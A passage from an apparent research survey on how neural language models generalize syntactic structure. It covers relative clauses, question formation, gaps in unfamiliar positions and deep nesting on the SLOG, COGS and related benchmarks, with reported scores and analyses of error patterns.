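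Evidence on subject position comes from a different kind of system, the learned parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. It correctly interpreted all 1,000 sentences with a relative clause on the indirect object, so it can evidently find the end of a clause, but it failed on 953 of the 1,000 sentences with a relative clause on the subject. It scored zero whether the gap in the relative clause was the agent, theme or recipient of its verb.

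The 47 successes are puzzling. The paper attributes them to the relative clause being inside a complement clause, away from the main subject. But its example begins "The girl that the duck broke hoped", so the relative clause modifies "the girl", which is the subject of the main clause.

### Typical errors

In the most common error on "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", the models give the object of the main clause to the verb of the relative clause:

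```
Expected:  give.agent(x1, Emma) AND give.recipient(x1, x3)
           AND give.theme(x1, x7) AND cat(x3) AND cat.nmod(x3, x5)
           AND sleep.agent(x5, x3) AND fish(x7)

Output:    give.agent(x1, Emma) AND give.theme(x1, x3)
           AND cat(x3) AND cat.nmod(x3, x5)
           AND sleep.agent(x5, x3) AND sleep.theme(x5, x7) AND fish(x7)
```

In the output, Emma gave away a cat, and the cat slept a fish. The recipient is missing, and "sleep" has an object, which it never takes. The model correctly links the cat to the gap in the relative clause, `sleep.agent(x5, x3)`, but makes the clause too long by including the fish.

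The output would have the right form for a more familiar sentence, "Emma saw a cat that ate a fish". The two sentences have the same sequence of word classes, so even the variable numbers match. Only the verbs distinguish them, because "gave" needs a recipient and "slept" takes no object. To avoid the error, a model has to use these properties of the verbs to decide where the clause ends. This may also be why LLaMA does so much worse here than on subjects, since no familiar sentence has the same sequence of word classes as "A cat that slept ate a fish".

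Another error explains why the second row of the table is harder than the first, although the modifier comes last in both. In "Emma gave a fish to the cat on the mat", an example from Li and colleagues, the models often attach "on the mat" to the fish, producing `fish.nmod.on(x3, x9)` instead of `cat.nmod.on(x6, x9)`. They behave as if a modifier always belonged to the first noun after the verb, which is compatible with the training data. The same rule gives the right answer for "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", where the cat is the first noun after the verb, and all three models score above 95 percent on such sentences. High scores on the passive sentences may therefore reflect very little generalization.

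For subjects, Li and colleagues single out the error of choosing the wrong noun, such as reading "A cat on the mat froze" to mean that the mat froze. Bruns counted these errors in ten small Transformers. On sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it, the models produced 767 formulas with a single wrong part. The wrong part was the agent in 765 of these, and in 740 of those the model had chosen the noun nearest the verb. When the agent had two nested prepositional phrases, the model chose the nearest noun in all 22 cases. The count leaves out formulas with several errors, which are also common. Using three or four layers instead of two did not improve accuracy.

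Bruns had predicted this error with a handwritten program that uses only operations a Transformer can carry out. The program matches each sentence against 19 fixed patterns and has no rule that combines a noun and its modifier into a larger noun phrase. When it identifies the participants of an event, it skips any noun that follows a preposition. With this rule, it scored 92 percent on prepositional phrases moved to the subject. A model could therefore do well on that test without learning the general rule NP → NP PP.

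A similar shortcut for relative clauses would have to skip everything from "that" to the end of the clause, which is harder because the program would first have to find the end. Without such a rule, choosing the nearest noun would make Max the one running in "The dog that Max saw ran". But it would give the right answer in "The cat that froze smiled", so the failures on sentences of that kind must have another cause. Li and colleagues don't give an example of what the models produce for these sentences.

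### The effect of the output format

Li and colleagues also released a version of SLOG with simpler formulas that have no variables, so "A cat slept" becomes `sleep(agent=cat)`. On subject-modifying relative clauses, this change raised T5's score from 0.2 to 60.8 percent and LLaMA's from 29.5 to 73.9 percent. The Transformer trained from scratch stayed at 0.1 percent. On subjects with prepositional phrases, T5 scored 73.2 percent and LLaMA 93.4 percent.

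Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two formats directly, because the simpler one loses information. The formula `want(agent=cat, xcomp=sleep(agent=cat))` could mean that a cat wanted to sleep or that it wanted another cat to sleep. This matters for relative clauses, because the filler and the gap must refer to the same thing. Still, a formula that makes Max the runner in "The dog that Max saw ran" is wrong in either format. T5's improvement therefore suggests that it can often find the right subject, and that much of its difficulty is in writing the longer formulas with numbered variables. Pretraining probably matters too, since the Transformer trained from scratch did not improve.

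The format also affects comparisons between publications. For instance, *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports SLOG results for the version without variables, so they can't be compared with the scores in the tables above.

Relative clauses on subjects have remained difficult when the output contains variables. When Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, participial phrases and plurals to the noun phrases in SLOG's training data, a small Transformer's accuracy on prepositional phrases moved to the subject rose from nearly zero to about 35 percent. Its accuracy on relative clauses moved to the subject rose from 0.0 to 1.8 percent, the smallest gain among the seven tests that put a modified noun in a new role. Wei's parser averages 90.7 percent over all 17 types but scores lowest on this one, at 52.0 percent. The same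 parser scored 61.9 percent on these sentences with a weaker pretrained encoder, so a stronger encoder did not help.

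## Question formation: statements whose subject contains a relative clause

A second test also withholds relative clauses on subjects, but it does not use logical forms. The model reads a statement, such as "The newts do see my yak", and turns it into a yes-no question, "Do the newts see my yak?" English does this by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "do" or "has", to the front. When a relative clause adds another auxiliary, the model has to choose which one to move, and the training questions include no examples with the clause on the subject.

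The test comes from Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He claimed that children hardly ever hear questions that reveal which auxiliary to move, but that they all learn the right rule, so people must have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure. Some linguists dispute how rare these questions are. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they make up less than 0.1 percent of the sentences spoken to children, and reports about 0.2 percent in its own corpus. It also cites an experiment in which children older than about four and a half consistently moved the right auxiliary.

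### Two rules that fit the training data

Most later studies use the version of the test that McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each statement tells the model either to copy the statement or to turn it into a question. The standard training set has 100,000 examples, about half of each kind:

| | Copy the statement | Turn it into a question |
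| --- | --- | --- |
| No relative clause | in training | in training |
| Object-modifying relative clause | in training | in training |
| Subject-modifying relative clause | in training | held out |

One statement that the model must turn into a question in training is "The newts do see my yak who does fly". The answer is "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Two rules produce it. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In every training question these are the same word. They differ only when a relative clause on the subject puts another auxiliary in front of the main one:

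```
Statement:          The newts who don't fly do see my yak.
Linear rule:        Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?
Hierarchical rule:  Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?
```

The first word of the output is enough to tell the rules apart. McCoy and colleagues score only this word because most of their networks almost never got a whole held-out question right under either rule, as they cut sentences short or confused similar words. The test leaves out statements in which both auxiliaries are the same. It also leaves out those in which one is singular and the other plural, since the number of the subject would reveal which auxiliary is the main one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a finer score, the probability the model assigns to the main auxiliary as the first word.

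A network that picked one of the two auxiliaries at random would score 50 percent, so a score near zero means that the network consistently applies the linear rule. A high score is harder to interpret, because in the example above a network could find the right auxiliary by ignoring any that comes directly after "who". This shortcut fails on object-gap relative clauses, as in "my vultures that our peacock hasn't applauded haven't read", where "hasn't" comes after "peacock".

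### Differences from semantic parsing

SLOG's training data for semantic parsing contains no main-clause subjects with relative clauses. The training data for question formation contains thousands of them in the copying examples, so only turning these sentences into questions is new. But the copying examples may not help much, because a model can copy a sentence word by word without working out its structure.

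Question formation also differs from SLOG in that a simple linear rule fits every training question, so a failure has an obvious explanation. No equally simple rule explains why models fail on SLOG sentences such as "The cat that froze smiled". Question formation also requires less of the model, which only has to find where the subject ends. The output consists of words from the input, and the model doesn't have to connect "newts" to the gap before "don't fly".

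### Recurrent networks, tree-structured networks and Transformers

McCoy and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network: the simple type that Elman used, the LSTM, and the GRU, a close relative of the LSTM. They combined each with three ways of looking back at the input while writing the output: none, by position, or by content. Each combination had 100 runs with different random starting points. The median percentages of correct first words on the held-out questions were:

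| Network | No looking back | By position | By content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent network | (failed on familiar sentences) | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The large difference between GRUs and LSTMs is surprising because engineers often treat them as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from counting. Some of an LSTM's internal values can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so track their positions, while a GRU's values stay between −1 and 1. When the researchers limited the LSTM's values in the same way, its score with position-based attention rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent. Scores also varied by chance between runs, and the simple recurrent network with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17 to 90 percent.

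The GRU's 78 percent does not show a general tendency toward hierarchical rules. In a second task, the networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present, for example "my zebra by the yaks swam" to "my zebra by the yaks swims". The training data were also consistent with a linear rule, in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. On the held-out sentences, no ordinary recurrent network got more than 4 percent of the main verbs right.

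Only one network followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, with 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on tense. Its computations followed the sentence's syntax tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. It also got 69 percent of the held-out questions entirely right. It could have learned the linear rule, because it did so perfectly when the training data required it. But it had considerable help, since it received the correct tree for the output as well as the input, as DuSell and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*. With trees that ignored the real phrases, its score on questions fell to 5 percent. An ordinary GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text reached only 35 percent.

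Transformers at first did even worse than recurrent networks. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained each type of network ten times, and all of them did well on familiar sentences. On the held-out questions, the best type of recurrent network scored a median of 32.9 percent and the Transformer 0.03 percent, with almost no variation between the Transformer's runs.

Another of their tasks was semantic parsing. This time the training data included modified subjects, but never together with "himself" or "herself". At test, the Transformers mostly interpreted "The boy by the king sees himself" as saying that the boy sees the king. They identified the boy as the one who sees, as the training data had taught them to, but connected "himself" to the nearest noun before the verb. So even with a familiar modified subject, they used the linear rule where the training data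 didn't determine the interpretation.

### Longer training and the training objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed earlier failures mainly to stopping training too soon. Researchers usually stop once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences no longer improves. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, with ten runs per model size. At the best model size, the average first-word score on held-out questions rose from below 40 percent at the usual stopping point to nearly 90 percent by the end. They call this delayed improvement structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

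Among models with two to ten layers, most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, whereas very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. The earlier Transformers often had one of the unsuccessful depths. The best depth was also the one at which a tree-structured network could most closely imitate the model's internal computation. But models that failed the test also had internal trees close to the correct syntax, so roughly correct trees are not enough to pass it.

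Long training was not enough either. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers for just as long with five different objectives, which define what the model has to predict. Language modeling, which Murty and colleagues had also used, makes the model predict every word of both the statement and the question from the words before it. The sequence-to-sequence objective used in the earlier studies makes it predict only the words of the question. With language modeling, the models averaged about 75 percent over five runs, and some runs reached 100 percent. None of the other four objectives produced a perfect run at the standard settings.

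When Ahuja and colleagues varied the settings, the best alternative to language modeling averaged 60 percent, with three of five runs perfect. Like language modeling, it uses a single network to predict word by word, but only the predictions of the question's words count in training. GRUs also generalized hierarchically with language modeling and failed with the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect is not specific to Transformers.

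Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler explanation of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for moving one word. They compared grammars by their probability given the data:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right is higher for a grammar that makes the observed sentences likely, and the second is higher for a simpler grammar. Transformers trained to choose the right verb form tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and failed to do so in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is correlational and comes from a simpler task than question formation.

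Subject-verb agreement may be a more concrete reason. McCoy and colleagues note that in "my walrus by the yaks does read", "does" agrees with "walrus", not with the nearer noun "yaks". A language model has to predict "does" before seeing it, so identifying the subject helps. A sequence-to-sequence model reads the whole statement first and can copy the word.

Ahuja and colleagues also searched for each rule inside a language model that was partway through training and scored 30 percent. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and left everything else unchanged. The model scored 100 percent on the held-out questions with one set of heads switched off and 0 percent with another. They found the first set using 100 examples of the held-out kind, much as Kumon and Yanaka did when looking for subnetworks on prepositional phrases. The method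 found neither rule in untrained networks, so it did not create the rules.

Both rules remained in the model until the end of training, even as its answers became more hierarchical. Then the researchers added 10,000 questions whose subjects contained relative clauses to the 100,000 training examples. The model soon answered perfectly, and they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule.

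### The sentences that the model only copies

The copying examples largely determine which rule a language model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept all the training questions and changed only these examples. Without copying examples, none of their 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule, and the result was the same when the copied statements had relative clauses only on objects. When all the copied statements had relative clauses on the subject, most runs did learn it. Every model was perfect on familiar kinds of questions.

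So the success of Transformers on this test depends on the very structure that SLOG withholds from main clauses.

With mixed copying data, accuracy on the held-out questions swung up and down throughout training in many runs, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100 percent on the held-out questions. An average such as the 75 percent reported by Ahuja and colleagues can therefore combine results from very different models. Qin and colleagues think this competition between rules also explains the delayed improvement, because a model whose data clearly favors one rule learns it without a long transition.

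The variety of the copied sentences also mattered, as Moisio and colleagues found for semantic parsing. Qin and colleagues used 50,000 copied statements with relative clauses on the subject and varied how many different syntax trees they had. With fewer than five trees, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but failed on others. Between about five and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule.

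Evidence for hierarchical structure does not always carry over from one part of training to another. When McCoy and colleagues taught a GRU the tense task with examples that allowed only the hierarchical rule, its score on questions rose only from 1 to 9 percent. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar transfer across languages, using verb agreement. They trained Transformers on one language and then on English text without sentences that reveal the hierarchical rule. Including such sentences in the first language raised accuracy in English by 1.7 points when that language was German, 0.5 points when it was Japanese and 5.5 points when it was also English. The English-to-English transfer failed when the two sets of text had separate vocabularies, so the models had apparently tied much of what they learned to particular words.

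### First words and whole questions

The high scores of the long-trained Transformers are based only on the first word, and a model can begin a question correctly and still get the rest wrong. DuSell and Cotterell measured the probability that models assign to the correct first word and to the whole correct question. They trained small Transformers as language models, without the extended training that Murty and colleagues used. On average, a standard model gave the correct first word a probability of 65 percent, but it gave the whole correct question only 0.5 percent and the whole question formed by the linear rule 11 percent. The first-word result alone would suggest that the model preferred the hierarchical rule.

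DuSell and Cotterell then replaced the attention in one of the model's five layers with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A stack suits nested clauses because the model can store the subject, process the relative clause and then retrieve the subject. The most successful version tracks several possible analyses of the sentence at once. It gave the whole correct question an average probability of 32 percent, although the five runs varied widely. It needed no syntax trees in training. In a version of the tense task, however, it slightly favored the linear rule.

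### Pretraining and ordinary text

Pretrained models learn the hierarchical rule much more easily than models trained from scratch. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions on the same kind of examples. BART moved the right auxiliary in 96 percent of the held-out questions and T5 in 87 percent, compared with 7 percent for a small Transformer trained from scratch. The multilingual T5 reached 99 percent, but the multilingual BART reached only 59. The same architectures with random starting weights mostly used the linear rule, so the improvement came from the pretraining.

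Yao and Koller found that BART and T5 scored zero on COGS sentences whose subjects contain prepositional phrases. The type of output probably explains much of the difference between those results and the ones on question formation, since English questions are much closer to the models' pretraining text than logical forms are. That text may also have contained questions of the held-out kind.

Yang and colleagues removed such questions from the training text itself. They trained Transformers on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, most of it transcribed speech. Instead of writing a question, the model had to give a higher probability to the correct one of two, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and a version that moves the wrong auxiliary. Guessing would give 50 percent. For comparison, they also trained a word-counting model like Brakel and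 Frank's:

| Percent correct | 10 million words | 30 million words | 50 million words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, revealing questions removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| Transformer, revealing questions included | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Counting model, revealing questions removed | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 |

Yang and colleagues take the Transformers' better-than-chance scores, here and on three other constructions, as a sign that these models can learn structural rules from indirect evidence. I find this unconvincing for questions, because the counting model scored higher even though it has no representation of clauses. Including the revealing questions at their natural rate made little difference, which suggests their rarity was not the main obstacle for these models. Object-gap relative clauses were especially hard, with scores close to chance even after 100 million words.

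The difficulty largely disappears when models are trained on far more text, with the revealing questions left in. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger of these Transformers, scored 78.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every type of question in the test.

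## SLOG: gaps in positions not seen in training

Some SLOG tests move a relative clause from the object to the subject but keep the clause's form familiar. Others put the gap in a position not seen in training. If a model had learned from subject and direct-object gaps that a filler supplies whichever phrase its clause is missing, it could apply that rule to any other gap.

### The tests and the scores

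In the training data, the gap in a relative clause is either the subject ("the boy that __ ate a cake") or the direct object ("the boy that Emma loved __"). The test uses indirect-object gaps, as in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to __". Only the position of the gap is new, because the training data already includes relative clauses with ditransitive verbs, which take both a direct and an indirect object. Moisio and colleagues quote the training sentence "Benjamin snapped a cookie that Michael served __ to Olivia".

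The training questions are more limited, and all ask about the subject ("Who saw the cat?") or direct object ("What did Emma see __?") of a simple transitive verb. A question like "Who did Noah give the cake to __?" therefore differs from them in both its ditransitive verb and its indirect-object gap. Five other types of question ask about subjects and direct objects in sentence structures that the training questions lack, though the training data contains similar statements for each type, such as "Emma said that the cat saw a fish".

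Li and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, in percent, ignoring the order of terms and the numbering of variables:

| Type | Example | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative clause, indirect-object gap | Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to __. | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Indirect-object question | Who did Noah give the cake to __? | 42.4 | 0.4 | 73.5 |
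| Direct-object question, ditransitive verb | What did Emma give __ to the cat? | 16.0 | 98.5 | 8.6 |
| Active subject question | Who wanted to sleep? | 97.1 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| Passive subject question | Who was helped by Emma? | 31.9 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Question with a modified noun | What did the cat on a table see __? | 17.8 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| Question across a clause boundary | What did Emma say that the cat found __? | 4.9 | 24.9 | 3.0 |

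All three models do well on active subject questions, which have the same word order as statements. A model can interpret "Who wanted to sleep?" much like "Emma wanted to sleep", with a question mark in place of the name. Moisio and colleagues found that the few remaining errors of their small Transformers were systematic and occurred on questions such as "Who froze?" and "What rolled?" The subject of these questions is the theme, but in the training data these verbs mostly have an object, which makes the subject the agent.

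The scores for questions with modified nouns are harder to interpret, because they combine the easy modified direct objects with the difficult modified subjects.

### Swapping the theme and the recipient

On relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, all three models make the same error. Li and colleagues illustrate it with "Ella cooked the servant that Emma gave a tool to":

```
Expected:  *servant(x3); cook.agent(x1, Ella) AND cook.theme(x1, x3)
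           AND servant.nmod(x3, x6) AND give.agent(x6, Emma)
           AND give.theme(x6, x8) AND give.recipient(x6, x3)
           AND tool(x8)

Output:    *servant(x3); cook.agent(x1, Ella) AND cook.theme(x1, x3)
           AND servant.nmod(x3, x6) AND give.agent(x6, Emma)
           AND give.theme(x6, x3) AND give.recipient(x6, x8)
           AND tool(x8)
```

Emma should be giving a tool (x8) to the servant (x3), but in the output she gives the servant to a tool. The models connect the filler, the servant, to the right verb but assign it the wrong role.

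The models' output would be correct if the sentence had no final "to" and read "Ella cooked the servant that Emma gave a tool". The variable numbers would match too, because removing the last word doesn't change the positions of the others. The shorter sentence is odd, but the training data contains relative clauses of the same form, such as "a sandwich that the boy gave Emily".

Familiar relative clauses with "give" may therefore hurt performance more than they help. The Transformer and LLaMA score much higher on indirect-object questions, even though the training data has neither indirect-object gaps nor questions with ditransitive verbs. For these questions, the models have no equally close pattern to copy. However, T5 fails on both constructions.

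### The frequency of output sequences

Li and colleagues explain such errors by how often particular sequences occur in the training formulas. In direct-object questions, the Transformer and LLaMA often fail to produce the question mark:

```
What did Emma sell to Liam?

Expected:  sell.theme(x3, ?) AND sell.agent(x3, Emma)
           AND sell.recipient(x3, Liam)

Output:    sell.theme(x3, x5) AND sell.agent(x3, Emma)
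           AND sell.recipient(x3, Liam)
```

A variable, a question mark or a name can follow the comma in a term like `sell.theme(x3, ...)`. Li and colleagues found that themes with a variable are 20 times as frequent in the training data as themes with a question mark or a name. A model that has written the first half of the term may simply continue with a variable because that is the most common continuation.

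T5 makes a different error on indirect-object questions. In 94.6 percent of them, it assigns the question mark the role of theme, as in the training questions about direct objects. The correct term assigns the question mark the role of recipient, and no such term occurs in training.

The frequency count offers an explanation for the errors but doesn't predict which model will make them. All three models learned from the same formulas, yet T5 got 98.5 percent of the direct-object questions right. LLaMA's results are even harder to explain. It usually writes a recipient with a question mark, which is absent from the SLOG training data, but usually fails to write a theme with a question mark in direct-object questions, although that term does occur in training. The Transformer also scores higher on questions about the recipient (42.4 percent) than on direct-object questions (16.0 percent). If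 the frequency of individual terms determined accuracy, both models should do better on direct-object questions.

A simple word-order rule that treats a noun after the verb as the theme would fit these results better. The rule works for all the training questions, since "cat" is the theme in "Who saw the cat?" and no noun follows the verb in "What did Emma see?" In "Who did Noah give the cake to?", it correctly makes the cake the theme and leaves "who" as the recipient. In "What did Emma sell to Liam?", it wrongly makes Liam the theme, and the x5 in the models' output is Liam's position in the sentence. Frequency could still explain why the models write x5 instead of "Liam".

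Passive questions show the same pattern. For "What was eaten by Emma?", the Transformer and LLaMA output `eat.theme(x2, x4)`, which wrongly makes Emma (position 4) the theme. The Transformer's accuracy is near zero on passive questions about the theme, so most of its correct answers are presumably to questions about the recipient, such as "Who was given a cake?", where the noun after the verb is the theme. The models may have learned to label the noun after the verb as the theme, but Li and colleagues did not test for this.

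### What the opposite results imply

A model that had learned the general rule for gaps would do well on both direct-object and indirect-object questions. T5 does well only on direct-object questions, scoring 98.5 percent on them and 0.4 percent on indirect-object questions, while LLaMA does well only on indirect-object questions. A narrower rule could explain each model's results. T5 may always assign the theme role to the question mark in questions with "did", which is right for direct objects and wrong for indirect objects. LLaMA may always assign that role to the noun after the verb, which has the opposite result. If so, T5's high score on direct-object questions is not evidence that it learned the general rule.

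But the low scores don't prove that a model lacks the rule either. T5 got all the passive questions right, so if some of them ask about the recipient, it can write the very term that it fails to write in indirect-object questions. Its difficulty also depends heavily on the notation. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* gives scores for T5 on the version of SLOG without variables, ignoring the order in which the formula lists a verb's roles. In this table, the scores with variables are those of Li and colleagues:

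| T5, percent correct | With variables | Without variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative clause, indirect-object gap | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| Indirect-object question | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Direct-object question, ditransitive verb | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Passive subject question | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Question across a clause boundary | 24.9 | 40.4 |

The comparison is not exact, because the formulas without variables contain less information and their scores come from training settings chosen using a sample of the test sentences. Even so, the score on the same questions rose from 0.4 percent with variables to 100 percent without them, so T5 can evidently identify an indirect-object gap in a question. Someone who tested it only on formulas with variables would have concluded that it could not.

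LLaMA also improves on some tests without variables, from 15.3 to 96.0 percent on passive questions, but stays at about 3 percent on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap. Both models are pretrained, so the tests are truly held out only for the Transformer trained from scratch.

Some scores also vary widely between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation is 18.4 points for LLaMA's 73.5 percent on indirect-object questions and 13.5 points for the Transformer's 42.4 percent. A claim about either model based on a single run could easily be wrong. T5's pattern is stable, since its two opposite scores vary by less than one point.

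More training on syntax does not necessarily help with gaps. The same paper that tested T5 without variables also trained it to transform sentences according to their syntax trees before training it on SLOG. This raised its score on subject-modifying relative clauses from 70.4 to 89.4 percent, but lowered its score on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap from 62.9 to 16.5 percent.

### Reordered formulas and translation

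Moisio and colleagues reordered the terms in the formulas without changing the English sentences. This affected indirect-object questions more than any other SLOG test. With the terms in their usual order, small Transformers wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2 percent of these questions. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", they typically made the question mark both the theme and the recipient. In the new order, the term for the jacket comes before the term for the returning, and the error rate fell to 18.1 percent. Moisio and colleagues think the roles are easier to fill when the jacket is already in the formula.

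Reordering changes which terms follow one another, but not how often a theme occurs with a variable or with a question mark. Those counts therefore cannot explain the improvement, but a broader bias toward familiar sequences could.

In Kumon and colleagues' dataset for translation into Japanese, a Transformer trained from scratch correctly translated 43.2 percent of sentences with an indirect-object gap in a relative clause, compared with 4.7 percent on SLOG. Its errors also differed, since it usually treated the gap as the subject of the clause rather than the direct object. It correctly translated 73.8 percent of indirect-object questions and 84.7 percent of direct-object questions with ditransitive verbs.

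Kumon and colleagues suggest that the task is easier because the pieces of a correct translation all occur in the training data, whereas SLOG requires a new piece of formula. Japanese relative clauses also leave the gap empty, so the model doesn't have to state the filler's role. But their Transformer had six layers in each half instead of two and was trained differently, which may partly explain the higher scores.

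One of its errors closely resembles the repeated question mark. When asked to translate "What was seen?", the model produced a Japanese sentence with "what" as both subject and object. In its training data, "what" was always a direct object.

### Questions across a clause boundary

Questions that cross a clause boundary remain difficult with every kind of output. Li and colleagues found that the models fail on them in different ways:

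```
What did Liam say that the bear painted?

Expected:     *bear(x6); say.agent(x3, Liam) AND say.ccomp(x3, x7)
              AND paint.agent(x7, x6) AND paint.theme(x7, ?)

Transformer:  *bear(x6); say.agent(x3, Liam) AND say.theme(x3, ?)
              AND say.nmod(x3, x7) AND paint.agent(x7, x6)
              AND paint.theme(x7, ?)
```

The label "ccomp" marks a clause that completes the meaning of a verb, here the clause giving what Liam said. The Transformer replaces it with "nmod", the label for a relative clause, apparently because "that" introduces both kinds of clause in SLOG. It also makes "what" the object of "say", as if the question were "What did Liam say?", as well as the object of "painted".

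T5 and LLaMA most often label the clause correctly but omit `paint.theme(x7, ?)`, so their output represents the statement "Liam said that the bear painted" instead of a question.

Removing variables raises LLaMA's score on these questions from 3.0 to 35.7 percent, still far below its 96.0 percent on passive questions. In translation, the Transformer trained from scratch scored 19.8 percent and Llama 2 only 3.6 percent, although Llama 2 translated most other new structures much better. Parsers with a built-in grammar can also fail on these questions, but for different reasons.

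Li and colleagues attribute the omitted term to the long distance between "what" and its gap. The Transformer's errors with "that" suggest the clause boundary itself is also a problem. These questions cannot separate the two explanations, because the words that introduce the second clause also increase the distance.

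## Clauses nested more deeply than in training

COGS trains models on nesting depths of 0 to 2 and tests them on depths of 3 to 12. Each added clause makes a sentence longer as well as deeper, so a model may fail a test of recursion because it has no recursive rule or because it cannot write a formula longer than those it was trained on. SLOG tries to separate these two causes.

### Depth and length in SLOG

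The SLOG training data contains depths 0 to 2 and also depth 4. The tests cover depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. Depth is the number of phrases or clauses nested inside one another. A sentence of depth 3 is shorter than a comparable training sentence of depth 4, so length cannot explain a failure at depth 3. The tests cover three structures, and at depth 3 they look like this:

| Structure | Test sentence |
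| --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrases | Ava saw the cat on the mat on the floor in the office. |
| Complement clauses | Ava said that Emma liked that Max believed that the cat slept. |
| Center embedding | Emma bought the dress that the store that the girl that Max knew liked sold. |

The first two structures are tail-recursive. In the third, "store", "girl" and "Max" all come before any of their verbs, and the verbs follow in reverse order.

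Li and colleagues also divide the deeper test sentences by the length of the expected formula. The longest formula in training has 229 tokens, the units in which a model writes its output. The scores, in percent, are:

| Test | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth 3, prepositional phrases | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| Depth 3, complement clauses | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 |
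| Depth 3, center embedding | 0.0 | 64.1 | 50.7 |
| Depth 5–12, up to 229 tokens, prepositional phrases | 29.3 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
| Depth 5–12, up to 229 tokens, complement clauses | 3.0 | 17.7 | 40.2 |
| Depth 5–12, up to 229 tokens, center embedding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Depth 5–12, over 229 tokens, all three structures | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Transformer trained from scratch fails completely on center embedding at depth 3, although its training data contains both shallower and deeper center-embedded sentences. A model would behave this way if it had learned a separate output pattern for each depth instead of a rule that can repeat. T5 and LLaMA interpret at least half of the depth-3 sentences correctly, but both score zero by plain exact match, so their correct answers always differed from the reference in the order of terms or the numbering of variables.

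At greater depths, all three models lose accuracy even when the formula is no longer than those in training. LLaMA's accuracy falls from 98.1 to 40.2 percent on complement clauses and from 98.9 to 46.0 percent on prepositional phrases. These samples are not tiny, since the overall scores imply that about 30 percent of the deeper sentences with complement clauses, and 45 percent of those with prepositional phrases, have formulas no longer than those in training.

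For center embedding, the score of zero within the length limit is weak evidence, because few, if any, of the deeper sentences can fall within that limit. COGS splits a variable such as x3 into three tokens. Counted this way, the formula for a five-level example from Li and colleagues has about 260 tokens, and the formula for a four-level sentence with "the" before all six of its nouns has exactly 229. The result at depth 3 is better evidence on this structure.

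Depth thus causes errors that length does not explain. The effect of length is harder to isolate. No model got a formula longer than 229 tokens right, which fits a well-known weakness of Transformers with long sequences. But the sentences with these formulas were also all nested more deeply than the training sentences, and SLOG has no long sentences of familiar depth for comparison. A parser with a built-in grammar scored at least 99.5 percent on each of these tests, so the training data contains enough information for a system with the right assumptions.

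*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) separates length from nesting depth more cleanly, using symbol sequences. A model that learned to classify sequences of up to 12 symbols remained 100 percent accurate on flat sequences of 1,000 symbols but failed on purely nested ones with as few as two levels. Only a small fraction of its training examples were nested that deeply. When about 30 percent of the training examples had two to four levels of nesting, the same type of model generalized to ten levels, but its accuracy on long sequences declined.

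### Variable numbers that never occur in training

The deep sentences in COGS pose a further obstacle, unrelated to grammar, because COGS numbers variables by word position. Each additional prepositional phrase raises the highest number by three. The last noun in "John saw the ball in the bottle in the box" is x9, but with twelve prepositional phrases instead of two it would be x39.

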